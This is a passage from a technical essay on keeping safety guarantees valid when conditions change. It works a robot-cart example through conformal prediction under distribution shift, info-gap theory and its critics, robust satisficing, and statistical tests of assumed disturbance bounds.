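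Every method averaged at least 90% coverage, even though split conformal prediction fell below 90% in nearly half the trials. The exact correction fixed this with slightly larger sets. It leaves no margin above 90%, so its two results just below 90% are within the noise of 1,000 trials.

The sizes in the DRO rows exclude trials in which the method returned every possible answer. With the larger margin, this happened in 6% of the image trials and 16% of the question trials. Scores in both tasks can't exceed 1, so adding a fixed margin to a value already near 1 admits every answer. The driving task's score is a distance in metres, which has no upper limit, and there DRO did about as well as conformal prediction.

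### When past and future readings differ

In all three tasks, the researchers split the data at random, which makes the readings exchangeable. Data in real use may not be. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, calibrated image classifiers on two standard datasets and tested them on new images that other researchers had gathered by closely following the original procedures. Coverage fell from a target of 95% to 88% on one dataset, and from 90% to 80% on the other.

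Larger shifts reduce coverage more. When Long and colleagues added noise to the test images, average coverage under split conformal prediction fell from 87% at the mildest of five levels to 50% at the most severe, against a target of 90%. In the driving task, it would have been easy to misjudge which changes mattered. Coverage fell to 66.9% when they calibrated on vehicles going straight and tested on vehicles that were turning. But moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed the errors, since the rule's accuracy depends on how vehicles move rather than on the city.

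Sometimes the controller itself causes the shift. Suppose the cart's operators drive faster because of the 0.12-metre bound. Every bump now throws the cart further, and the slow-speed log no longer describes its motion. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the same circular dependence for a car and a pedestrian. The car's plan depends on how far the pedestrian may stray from the predicted path, and the pedestrian's behaviour depends on the car's plan. Recording pedestrians again under the new plan yields a new bound, which leads to another plan. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift and gives conditions under which repeated recalibration converges.

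Eventual convergence doesn't protect the pedestrian during the earlier rounds, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin at every round. They start with a radius large enough to be safe, such as 2 metres, run the resulting plan several times and calibrate a new radius from how the pedestrian moved. Before changing the plan, they calculate how far the change could shift the pedestrian's path. If the calibrated radius is 1.2 metres and the change could add 0.3 metres, the new plan must use a radius of 1.5 metres.

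The calculation relies on Lipschitz constants, which bound how strongly the pedestrian responds to small changes in the car's motion. Such a bound is doubtful for someone who either crosses or waits, because a slight change in speed may change the decision. The method also needs the first radius to be safe, and there is no earlier round from which to establish that.

### Allowing for an assumed shift

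The same kind of margin works for shifts with other causes. Long and colleagues consider changes in which a share ρ of the probability may move anywhere and the rest moves by at most η. Raising the conformal level by ρ and adding η to the resulting value restores the guarantee. Suppose a wet floor adds at most 0.01 metres to all but 1% of the cart's pushes. The logged maximum covered 98.5% of dry-floor pushes, so 0.13 metres covers at least 97.5% of wet-floor pushes, with the same 95% confidence.

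For the turning vehicles, Long and colleagues added a margin of 8 metres to a conformal bound already corrected for sampling error. Average coverage was 91.8% with a radius of 31.1 metres, compared with 66.9% and 20.3 metres for split conformal prediction. The margin accounts for 8 of the extra 10.8 metres and the correction for the rest. For the altered images, they chose η and ρ so that a simpler method would reach 90% average coverage at the mildest level of damage. With those values, their stricter method met its target at the two mildest levels, then degraded as the damage exceeded the allowance. They used shifted images to choose the allowance, whereas a designer has to choose it before the shift occurs. Long and colleagues acknowledge that every such method takes the size of the shift as an input, and leave estimating it as an open problem.

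### Estimating the shift from the data

Cauchois and colleagues try to estimate it. They assume that the future distribution of scores lies within a φ-divergence ball around the present one, and prove that the worst case over the ball is simply an ordinary conformal bound at a higher level. For the chi-squared divergence with radius ρ, a bound that covers a share b of present scores still covers at least

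b − √(ρ b(1 − b))

after any shift in the ball. The earlier change in the cart's routes, which doubled its crossings of the rough aisle, had a divergence of 0.11. To keep 95% coverage after any change of that size, the bound must cover 98.7% of pushes on the present routes.

Cauchois and colleagues choose ρ using variation within the calibration data rather than a record of past shifts. They draw thousands of random directions through the input space and, along each one, find the slice of data with the worst coverage. Each slice must hold a minimum share of the data (a third in one experiment). They then raise the bound until the worst slice reaches the target coverage for 95% of the directions, and calculate the ρ that corresponds to that bound.

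On the recreated image datasets, this method consistently increased coverage without making the sets of possible labels much larger. It assumes that future data will differ from present data no more than parts of the present data differ from the whole. Cauchois and colleagues call their approach well motivated but heuristic. It could prepare the cart for more trips through an aisle already in the log, but if every logged trip was on a dry floor, no part of the log resembles a trip on a wet floor.

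*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses current inputs to correct for an X-shift, a change in the inputs alone, by reweighting the calibration scores. The method cannot detect a Y|X-shift from inputs alone, so the designer must still assume a radius for it. Measuring the X-shift therefore reduces how much the designer must assume, but Y|X-shifts usually did more harm in the census and traffic data discussed earlier.

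### Adjusting the bound during operation

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without an assumed shift by correcting the bound as errors occur. Their method replaces the fixed miss rate δ with a working value αₜ and updates it after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(δ − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the bound and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.05 and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which widens the next bound, and each success raises it by 0.00025. It takes 19 successes to undo one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 1 in 20.

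The proof assumes nothing about the data. If αₜ falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite and the next prediction cannot miss, so αₜ can never drift far. Adding up the updates then shows that the miss rate over T steps differs from δ by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

With α₁ = 0.05, the bound for the cart is 0.19 after 1,000 steps, so the guarantee still allows a miss rate of 24%. The bound falls to one percentage point after 19,100 steps.

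The method did much better than that in tests. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 shares and the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 counties in 2020. They ordered the counties by time zone to imitate election-night reporting. The adaptive method's coverage stayed near its 90% target throughout. A fixed method's coverage dropped sharply whenever the count reached a new time zone, and it missed the target badly on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis.

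A correct average miss rate does not rule out dangerous moments. A rule that gave an infinite bound 19 times out of 20 and an impossible one the other time would also miss exactly 5% of outcomes. Several misses can also occur in a row. Suppose the cart meets a steady push of 0.25 metres while the ranked scores are still those from the dry floor. Only an infinite bound covers the push, and the rule gives one only when αₜ falls below zero, which takes eleven misses. The cart hits the shelves at the eighth step. The safe optimization method of Zhang and colleagues, which builds on online conformal prediction, has the same weakness.

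A larger γ makes the bound react faster but also swing more, and the best value depends on how quickly conditions change. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) tune γ during operation, so this rate of change need not be known. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) argues that earlier methods react slowly because they leave past predictions unchanged. Its method recalculates those predictions whenever new data arrive, and in its tests the intervals were up to about 30% narrower, with coverage close to the target.

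The original method also requires each outcome to be known before the next prediction is made. The cart can measure every push as it happens, but a hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and it can't count misses until then.

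## Info-gap theory and its critics

The methods described so far start from an assumed set, or from data that determine its size, and check whether the system is safe for everything in the set. In info-gap theory, the designer instead starts by specifying what the system must achieve, then calculates how far reality could depart from the nominal model before the system might fail. An information gap is the difference between what designers know and what they would need to know for a fully competent design. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, founded the theory. It grew out of research on mechanical reliability, according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, and researchers have since applied it to conservation, medicine, economics and other fields.

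### How wrong the model can be

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, builds each analysis from a model of the system, a requirement, and a family of sets U(α) around a nominal estimate. The number α is the horizon of uncertainty. At α = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and as α grows, each set contains all the smaller ones. The robustness radius of a decision q is

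α̂(q) = the largest α at which q meets the requirement for every u in U(α).

For the cart, the estimate is w = 0 and U(α) contains all pushes between −α and α. The error then stays within 5α, so the robustness radius for the 1 metre requirement is 0.2 metres.

One of Ben-Haim's own examples is a beam of length L that rests on supports at both ends and fails if the bending moment exceeds a critical value M. The designer expects an even load φ, but the true load may differ from it by up to α at any point. The worst moment occurs at the middle of the beam and equals (φ + α)L²/8, so the radius is

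α̂ = 8M/L² − φ.

A 4-metre beam with a critical moment of 1,000 newton-metres and an expected load of 300 newtons per metre has a radius of 200 newtons per metre. The designer can calculate this without knowing how heavy the load might become.

Stricter requirements reduce the radius. If the cart had to stay within 0.5 metres of the line, its radius would be 0.1 metres, which is less than the largest logged push. If a designer demands exactly the performance that the nominal model predicts, the radius is zero, because the slightest error in the model could cause a failure. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing, and it is a reason not to choose a design for its predicted performance alone.

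The theory also has an opportuneness function, which gives the smallest α at which some u in U(α) would produce an exceptionally good result. Suppose the floor slopes, and the operators estimate that it pushes the cart 0.04 metres per step towards the shelves. The cart should settle 0.2 metres from the line, and its robustness radius is 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16 metres. For the cart to settle within 0.05 metres, the push would have to fall to 0.01 metres per step, so its opportuneness is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Designers want a large robustness radius and a small opportuneness value.

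These aims often conflict. Moving savings into shares makes a modest return less certain but a very high one easier to reach. The aims need not conflict for the cart, since stronger steering improves both numbers. Ben-Haim's *Evidence and uncertainty* (2024) applies the conflict to learning. An engineer who loads a structure very heavily may discover a flaw in the model behind its design, but a test designed to produce surprises sacrifices robustness. Only the robustness radius matters for a safety guarantee.

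### Comparing designs without a bound

Info-gap theory is appealing because designers do not have to specify how large the uncertainty set is. Ben-Haim's 2024 paper says that there is "no known worst case" and lets the sets grow without limit. It concedes that info-gap analysis usually gives less insight into the uncertainty than other methods, but argues that designers can still use it when they know too little to apply those methods.

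Suppose the cart's designer considers a second steering system. It removes 40% of the error at each step, so the combined effect of past pushes is at most 2.5 times the largest push. But its cheaper sensor can be off by 0.3 metres, so the worst error is 0.3 + 2.5α, compared with 5α for the present system.

| Error limit, metres | Radius, present steering | Radius, stronger steering |
|---|---|---|
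| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The stronger steering is the better choice for the 1 metre limit, although the nominal model predicts a larger error for it. The designer can see this without deciding whether the worst push is 0.13 metres or 0.17. Ben-Haim makes a similar comparison in his lecture notes for a radio tower or other structure fixed at one end. Under a five-second load, stiffening the structure gives the larger radius while the load acts, and adding damping gives the larger radius afterwards.

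To turn a ranking into a guarantee, however, somebody still has to judge whether the pushes stay within the radius. Ben-Haim gives a similar condition in his notes, writing that a large radius justifies a decision if the sets represent realistic variation and include the true situation at some α. Judging the pushes this way is easier than naming the worst one, since the designer only has to be confident that the worst one is below 0.2 metres. But the ordinary proof gave the same threshold, and a designer who uses a hard bound has to make the same judgement.

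### Maximin and the radius of stability

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, began a campaign against info-gap theory at the end of 2006 and has called it "voodoo decision theory". He makes several separate arguments. The first concerns a claim in Ben-Haim's 2006 book that the theory is "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty".

Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, replies that it is a case of maximin, a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. Maximin judges each option by its worst possible outcome and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Sniedovich illustrates the rule with sealed envelopes, of which the reader may open one. One envelope contains either 201 or 202 dollars. Another may contain anything from 2 dollars to 500 million.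 Maximin chooses the first, because 201 is more than 2. In symbols, the rule is

max over d of min over s in S(d) of f(d, s),

where d is the decision, S(d) contains the states of the world that may follow it, and f is the payoff.

A short proof in Sniedovich (2011), *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, puts the robustness radius in this form. The decision-maker chooses α, then an imaginary opponent chooses u from U(α). The payoff is α if the requirement holds at u, and minus infinity if it does not. For the cart, choosing α = 0.15 gives a payoff of 0.15, because no push available to the opponent can cause a collision. Choosing α = 0.25 lets the opponent pick a steady push of 0.25 metres, which causes a collision and makes the payoff minus infinity. The best choice is 0.2, the robustness radius. To compare designs as well, the decision-maker chooses q and α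 together.

According to Sniedovich, Ben-Haim has replied that info-gap theory cannot be maximin because its sets grow without limit and so contain no worst case. This is true of the whole family of sets, since if pushes can be of any size, the cart has no largest possible error for a designer to minimise. But the proof requires only a worst case within each set U(α), and the calculation of the robustness radius already uses one.

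Maximin with a hard bound W and info-gap analysis can still lead to different choices because they require different inputs. At W = 0.10, the worst error is 0.5 metres with the present steering and 0.55 with the stronger steering, so maximin selects the present system. At W = 0.15, the worst errors are 0.75 and 0.675 metres, so it selects the stronger one. The info-gap choice changes from the present system to the stronger one when the error limit rises above 0.6 metres. Both methods use the same two formulas, but maximin compares the systems' errors at a fixed push, while info-gap analysis compares the largest push each system can take within a fixed error limit. A designer who knows the requirement better than the disturbance therefore has a practical reason to prefer info-gap analysis.

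Sniedovich's theorem is therefore correct and refutes the claim that info-gap is radically new, but it is no reason to avoid the method. The 2011 proof covers any problem in which a requirement must hold for every value in a set, which includes much of robust optimization and control. Sniedovich sees a practical benefit in recognising these as maximin problems, since maximin has decades of theory and solution methods.

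The second argument, from Sniedovich's *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), is that the robustness radius is the same as the radius of stability, which is the size of the largest region around a nominal value in which a system keeps some desired property. Sniedovich dates this measure to about 1960. The two definitions match, and the formulas of Trodden and colleagues for the largest tolerable disturbance give much the same measure for the best possible controller. Similar measures for learned models give the smallest shift in the data that makes performance unacceptable.

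The age of the radius of stability matters less than the purpose it was developed for. According to Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, researchers developed it to study small perturbations of a nominal value. Ben-Haim, however, recommends the same calculation when the nominal value may be badly wrong.

### Decisions that fail near the estimate but work elsewhere

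Suppose an unknown quantity u lies between 0 and 100, and the best estimate is 10. Decision A works if u is between 4 and 16, and decision B works if u is between 5 and 100. A works for all values within 6 of the estimate, while B works for all values within 5, so info-gap analysis ranks A above B even though A works on 12% of the range and B works on 95%.

The calculation for B stops at 5, the first value at which B fails, so values of u above 15 don't affect the result. B's radius would be the same if B worked only from 5 to 15, or if u could be as large as a million. Sniedovich calls the part of the range that has no influence a "No Man's Land" and argues that it grows with the severity of the uncertainty, because a larger range leaves more values unexamined.

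The ranking also depends heavily on the estimate. If the estimate were 11 instead of 10, A's radius would be 5 and B's would be 6, and the preference would reverse. This sensitivity would be tolerable with a good estimate, but Ben-Haim wrote in 2007 that the theory is useful when "our best models and data are highly uncertain", and unnecessary when designers understand the system well (quoted in Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*).

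Whether A is the better choice depends on the quality of the estimate. If the errors in the estimate were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, A would work with probability 99.7% and B with probability 99.4%. With a standard deviation of 4, A's probability would be 86.6% and B's 89.4%. Info-gap analysis picks A in both cases, so in this example it makes the wrong choice when the estimate is poor.

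Ben-Haim argues in a published reply, which Sniedovich also quotes, that the analysis is not local because the sets expand, usually without limit, as α grows. He adds in his 2024 paper that every possible value belongs to the sets from some α onwards. Both statements are true of the sets, but the robustness radius depends only on the sets up to the first failure. In the example, the sets eventually cover the whole range from 0 to 100, but the calculation for B still ends at a distance of 5.

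Even so, the objection has less force than Sniedovich's language suggests, because it applies only when each decision works at some values where the other fails, as with A and B. If one decision works everywhere that another does, and at other values too, its radius can't be smaller, however poor the estimate. This is the case with the cart's two steering systems. With the 1 metre limit, larger pushes are always more dangerous, so the system that tolerates 0.28 metres is safe against every bound that the other can handle.

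Sniedovich also argues from the maxim "garbage in, garbage out" that a poor estimate cannot yield a reliable decision. This is too strong, because a decision is safe even with a poor estimate if the radius around that estimate covers every plausible value. For example, if a physical argument showed that pushes never exceed 0.15 metres, the cart's radius of 0.2 would be sufficient even if zero were a bad estimate of the typical push. The method cannot replace that physical argument. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, has good reason to object to its use where the estimate is poor, the range of possible values is vast and nobody knows how likely any of them are.

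### Scaling the sets

When several quantities are uncertain, the designer also has to decide how fast each may vary as α grows, and this choice can change which decision looks more robust. Suppose decision A tolerates errors of up to ±2 in one parameter and ±6 in another, while B tolerates ±3 in each. If both parameters may vary by α, the radius of A is 2 and that of B is 3, so B looks more robust. If the first parameter may vary by only α/3, A reaches both its limits at α = 6, while B still reaches its second limit at α = 3. The radii are then 6 and 3, so A looks more robust.

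The choice of scale can change which design is preferred, even with one unknown. In the earlier example, the sets extended equally far above and below the estimate of 10. A designer who thinks in ratios might instead use sets containing all values from 10/(1 + α) to 10(1 + α). A fails when u exceeds 1.6 times the estimate, so its radius is 0.6. B fails when u falls below half the estimate, so its radius is 1. A is no longer preferred, because B now has the larger radius.

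The cart's designer may be uncertain about the factor 0.8 as well as the pushes. If the factor may rise by sα while pushes reach α, where s expresses how uncertain the factor is compared with the pushes, the worst error is α/(0.2 − sα). The radius is then 0.2/(1 + s), which is 0.1 metres if s = 1 and 0.133 metres if s = 0.5. The usual shortcut of allowing the same percentage error in every quantity fails here because the nominal push is zero, so a percentage error would allow no pushes at all.

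In Ben-Haim's lecture notes, designers can set these relative rates from prior information. If turbulence affects a beam most strongly in the middle, the allowed deviation can follow a sine curve that falls to zero at the ends. For the 4-metre beam above, this raises the radius from 200 to 247 newtons per metre. Ben-Haim describes knowledge as a source of robustness, and the larger number is legitimate if engineers have evidence for the curve. But the beam is no stronger, and radii calculated with differently shaped sets aren't comparable.

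This reply answers the objection when such information exists. It is less helpful under the severe uncertainty for which Ben-Haim recommends the theory, since someone who knows almost nothing about two parameters is unlikely to know that one is three times as uncertain as the other. The designer must still choose the shape of the set, though no longer its size, and the ranking can depend on that choice.

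Other methods have the same problem. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that each type of ambiguity set implies its own measure of robustness. A decision can do well on one measure and badly on another, and protecting it against one kind of change can make it more sensitive to other kinds than a decision that ignores uncertainty. Scaling is therefore a reason to report a set's shape as well as its radius, whatever the method.

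### Other assessments and a disputed climate study

The philosopher Jan Sprenger gave a more favourable assessment in a paper presented in 2010, which Sniedovich quotes at length in the same series of reviews. Sprenger values info-gap theory for making robustness part of the analysis from the start, and for letting scientists work from their best model without averaging over many models. But Sprenger also questions the reliance on one estimate from one model, which may be badly biased, and objects that even standard texts do not discuss the choice of scale. Sprenger thinks the scientists concerned should decide whether these problems matter in a given case. Sniedovich finds this naive, because many of the disputed applications come from such scientists.

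Sprenger also suspects that the method may mislead for strongly nonlinear systems such as the climate, because the values at which a policy works may form an irregular region. Suppose a third decision, C, works at every value from 0 to 100 except those between 15 and 16. With an estimate of 10, its radius is 5, so info-gap analysis ranks it below A, which fails at every value above 16.

A 2012 climate policy study by Jim Hall, Robert Lempert and colleagues became part of the dispute. It compared info-gap analysis with Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method developed at the RAND Corporation that tests policies against many plausible futures instead of working outwards from one estimate. The study used the two methods to compare greenhouse gas emissions paths, given that the climate might respond abruptly beyond an uncertain threshold. Sniedovich reviewed a draft in 2011 and later published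 an objection to the final version under the heading "Fooled by local robustness ... again!", as listed in *Risk Analysis 101*.

Ben-Haim summarises the results differently, saying that info-gap analysis and RDM made broadly similar recommendations that differed in detail. The methods treated gains and losses differently and carried out their steps in a different order. Because RDM considers futures far from any single estimate, the agreement is some evidence that info-gap analysis did not overlook anything decisive in this case. It doesn't answer the general objection, since the methods may give different recommendations on another problem where policies behave like A and B.

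Ben-Haim also cites a 2016 comparison by Roach and colleagues on water supply. Robust optimization found cheaper strategies than info-gap analysis, which the researchers attributed to info-gap's stricter robustness test. However, the info-gap method evaluated only strategies the researchers had chosen beforehand, while the optimization could search for new ones, so the search may account for part of the cost difference.

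In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise two philosophical questions about robust satisficing, the rule of choosing whatever achieves an acceptable result over the widest range of conditions. They discuss the rule as RDM uses it, but the questions also apply to info-gap theory. The first is whether the rule seems sensible only because people tacitly assume that a wider range is more likely to contain the truth. The bell-curve calculation for A and B supports this suspicion, because A's larger radius was an advantage only under certain probabilities. The second is why anyone should settle for an acceptable result when they could look for the best decision that is also robust. A safety requirement partly answers this, since the cart gains little from staying within 0.3 metres of the line instead of 0.6 but must not reach 1 metre.

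### Robust satisficing with probability distributions

Researchers in optimization have adopted the idea of starting from a target. Long, Sim and Zhou, in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the decision-maker for an acceptable expected loss τ instead of the radius of an ambiguity set. With a Wasserstein distance W₁ from the log P_N, their model finds the decision x with the smallest κ for which

E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] ≤ τ + κ W₁(P, P_N) for every distribution P.

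The fragility, κ, limits how quickly the expected loss can exceed the target as the true distribution moves away from the logged one.

Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, credit the idea of robust satisficing to a 2011 paper that Ben-Haim wrote with Barry Schwartz and Cliff Dacso. Ben-Haim and his co-authors argued that maximising expected utility can be self-deceptive when nobody knows the probabilities. Like info-gap theory, the 2022 optimization model uses an acceptable target and does not fix a radius in advance. It replaces the uncertain estimate with recorded data and changes what counts as robust.

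The cart's two steering systems show the difference. The logged pushes average 0.04 metres, so the average error is at most 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 metres with the present steering and 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.4 metres with the stronger steering. Suppose the operators would accept an average error of 0.45 metres, and no push can exceed 0.15 metres. The most extreme distribution then has every push at 0.15 metres, which is 0.11 metres from the logged distribution.

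| Steering | Average error, log | Largest distance at which the target still holds | Average error, most extreme distribution | Fragility κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 2.73 |
| Stronger | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.675 | 2.05 |

All the errors in the table are upper bounds. The third column gives the info-gap robustness radius, which is larger for the present steering. The stronger steering has the lower fragility, because fragility covers every distribution and the stronger steering misses the target by less in the worst of them. For the present steering, κ is (0.75 − 0.45)/0.11 = 2.73. Distributions far from the log, which an info-gap calculation would have left out, determine the result.

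This removes the kind of locality Sniedovich objects to, though the distances are still measured from the log. It also avoids zeroing. If the operators set the target at 0.2 metres, the loss predicted from the log for the present steering, that steering's robustness radius would be zero, but its fragility would be 5. However, the target is no longer a firm requirement, because the loss may exceed it by an amount proportional to the distance.

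### What the target replaces

The data also provide a statistical guarantee. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) shows that for every distance r, the probability that the true expected loss exceeds τ + κr is at most the probability that the true distribution lies more than r from the log. For the cart, the earlier formula put the true distribution within 0.0144 metres of the log with 95% confidence. With the same confidence, the average error with the present steering is at most 0.45 + 2.73 × 0.0144, or about 0.49 metres. Ordinary DRO with the same radius gives a tighter bound of 0.2 + 5 × 0.0144, or about 0.27 metres. The satisficing bound is looser because it comes from a single line, τ + κr, that must bound the expected loss at every distance.

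A decision-maker with a real target, such as a budget, may find that target easier to state than a radius. Without one, choosing a target can be as hard as choosing a radius. Sim and colleagues prove that, for a given radius, a suitably chosen target makes the satisficing solution coincide with the DRO solution. Since theoretical radii are hard to calculate, they suggest setting the target by taking the best average result in the data and relaxing it by a multiple of its standard error. If the cart's pushes have a standard deviation of 0.03 metres, the standard error of the average error is about 5 × 0.03/√200, or 0.011 metres. With a multiple of 2, the target would be about 0.22 metres. This target depends on the amount of data, not on what the operators need, and it moves closer to the log's average with more data.

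Published tests of robust satisficing are encouraging. Long, Sim and Zhou found that its solutions performed better on new data in investment and inventory planning. Sim and colleagues report that it produced higher average rewards and lower risk in choosing wine investments and setting prices than a method that treats predictions as correct, especially when data were scarce. Ramachandra and colleagues cite further studies in which it generally did better than DRO when cross-validation was used to set the satisficing target and the DRO radius. Melvyn Sim helped develop the method and co-wrote all these papers, so independent comparisons would be useful. Performance on new data from the same source is also weak evidence of how the method handles a change of conditions.

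Other researchers have stayed closer to the original robustness radius. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) fixes an acceptable cost and an acceptable probability of failure, then finds the decision that meets both over the largest possible Wasserstein ball. In the paper's tests, this was generally easier to compute than fixing the radius and minimising the probability of failure, and it gave slightly more robust results on new data. The method is close to an info-gap analysis of probability distributions, except that it is centred on logged data instead of a guess.

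Work from 2026 brings robust satisficing closer to both maximin and conformal prediction. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) applies robust satisficing to a seller who doesn't know how much buyers are willing to pay. The paper solves the corresponding worst-case problem for each possible radius, then finds the fragility at which the seller just reaches the target. As in Ben-Haim's version, the calculation relies on worst cases inside sets of increasing size.

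*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) replaces the distance between distributions with a conformal score, such as the size of a prediction error. Its guarantee limits how far an actual outcome can miss the target, given the size of that error, whereas the earlier model limits only the expected loss. Limiting individual outcomes is more relevant to safety because a system with a low expected loss can still have a collision. If the score stays below some value in 95% of cases, the miss in those cases is at most that value times the fragility.

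In the earlier model, the operators could address collisions by defining the loss as the probability of a push of 0.2 metres or more and setting the target to zero. Such a push is at least 0.08 metres larger than any in the log, so if pushes have no upper limit, the fragility is 1/0.08, or 12.5 per metre. For the wet floor described earlier, at a distance of 0.01 metres from the log, the model guarantees only that at most 12.5% of pushes reach 0.2 metres. No push there would exceed 0.13 metres, but the operators can rely on this only if they know how water affects the floor.

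## Testing whether the assumed set holds

Whichever method the cart's designer uses, the guarantee rests on an assumption about the world, such as "no push exceeds 0.15 metres". A single recorded push of 0.16 metres would refute this assumption, but even a million smaller pushes could not confirm it, because the next one might still exceed the limit. In *Model Validation*, Smith and Doyle (1992) call the term "model validation" misleading because engineers can only invalidate a model. In *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025) borrow a word from the philosopher Karl Popper and call a model that has survived its tests "unfalsified".

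### Could the set have produced this record?

Smith and Doyle work in robust control, the design of controllers for a whole set of possible systems. Their models include a disturbance w and a modeling error Δ, both unknown but within assumed limits. Given an experiment's known inputs and measured outputs, they check whether any pair (w, Δ) within those limits makes the model produce exactly those outputs. If no pair does, the data refute the model. The test needs no assumptions about the physical system because all the assumptions are part of the model being tested.

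Their method needs frequency-domain measurements and disturbances of limited energy, and they admit that these requirements rule out many experiments. Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, use the readings in the order they arrive and reduce the question to convex feasibility problems or linear programs, which computers can solve efficiently.

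Suppose the cart's sensor is accurate to within 0.02 metres and gives the four readings below over three steps. The last column starts from the largest possible error in the first reading, 0.02 metres, and adds a push of 0.15 metres at every step.

| Step | Reading | Smallest true error | Largest error if W = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.166 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.283 |
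| 3 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.376 |

At step 3 the true error is at least 0.40 metres, but pushes within the set can't take it beyond 0.376 metres, so W = 0.15 is inconsistent with the record. No single step shows this, because a push of at most 0.144 metres can explain each step on its own. But explaining the first step this way requires the sensor to have read too high at step 1, while explaining the second requires it to have read too low at step 1.

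The smallest W consistent with the whole record is 0.16 metres. Hühnerbein and colleagues call this the optimistic answer and prove that adding data can never lower it. Their pessimistic answer is the smallest set that contains every disturbance the data allow. For the cart, that is 0.216 metres, which is the push at the first step if the error went from −0.02 to 0.20. The safety proof holds for the optimistic value, with a worst error of 0.8 metres, but fails for the pessimistic one. Both answers would be 0.18 metres if the sensor were exact, and the pessimistic answer would be infinite if the sensor's error had no limit.

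The record shows that the assumptions cannot all be true, but not which one is false. If a heavy load has raised the cart's factor from 0.8 to 0.9, pushes of up to 0.143 metres can explain the same readings, so the bound W = 0.15 could still hold. But with the higher factor, those pushes can eventually carry the cart 1.43 metres from the line. Smith and Doyle point out that engineers can blame a mismatch entirely on noise or entirely on model error, and in practice run many experiments to separate the two. The cart's operators could start some runs on the line, where a wrong factor has no effect on the first step, and others half a metre away, where a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.8 adds 0.05 metres to that step.

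Smith and Doyle also suggest repeating the calculation while the system runs. If the smallest explanation grows from week to week, a part may be wearing out, and a sudden jump may mean something has broken.

### Sets too large to fail

The cart's log of 200 readings, none above 0.12 metres, is consistent with W = 0.15. It is equally consistent with W = 5, which no plausible record could refute and which is useless for a proof. Consistency with a record supports an assumed set only if the record would probably have refuted the set had it been wrong. The cart's log was recorded on dry floors, so it was unlikely to refute a claim about wet floors.

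Designers can also keep one assumption from being refuted by loosening another. If the operators allow for a sensor error of 0.05 metres instead of 0.02, the four readings above no longer rule out W = 0.15. Every allowance in the model makes the test easier to pass, so the operators need to determine the sensor's accuracy from separate measurements before they look at the record.

Ambiguity sets are harder to refute than hard bounds. The type-1 Wasserstein ball described earlier contains distributions that give a small probability to a push of any size, so no single push can refute it. That requires a statistical test on many readings.

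### How many readings reveal a change

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. Suppose the operators know the average push on the dry floor exactly, and its standard deviation is 0.03 metres. To detect a rise of Δ in the average with 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, they need about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.03/Δ)²

independent readings. The numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution.

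| Change | What the operators test | Readings for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Every push grows by 0.01 metres | average push | 56 |
| Every push grows by 0.001 metres | average push | 5,565 |
| One push in 1,000 becomes 0.25 metres | average push | about 130,000 |
| One push in 1,000 becomes 0.25 metres | any push above 0.2 metres | 1,609 |

Detecting a change one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as much data. Rare large pushes barely affect the average, so testing the average is a poor way to detect them, even though they matter most for a collision.

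The operators estimated the dry-floor average from 200 readings, so they do not know it exactly. Allowing for this raises the number of new readings needed in the first row from 56 to 78. In the second row, no number of new readings is enough. The error in the old average is about 0.002 metres, twice the change they are looking for, and this limits the test's power to about 12%.

These figures also assume independent readings. Suppose the cart works near an open door and the wind differs from one afternoon to the next. Readings from the same afternoon then resemble one another. If any two of them have a correlation of ρ, n readings from one afternoon fix the long-run average only as well as

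n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 200 readings from one windy afternoon are worth about 10, and so are 20,000. Twenty readings from each of ten afternoons are worth about 69. Treating the 200 as independent also produces false alarms. A test designed to raise them 5% of the time would raise them about 36% of the time, because it would mistake one afternoon's wind for a lasting change.

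### Testing at every step

A runtime monitor has to test continually, which makes a false alarm more likely. A hundred independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one. A hard bound avoids this problem because a single push above W refutes the bound. For assumptions about probabilities, several recent monitors use a method based on betting.

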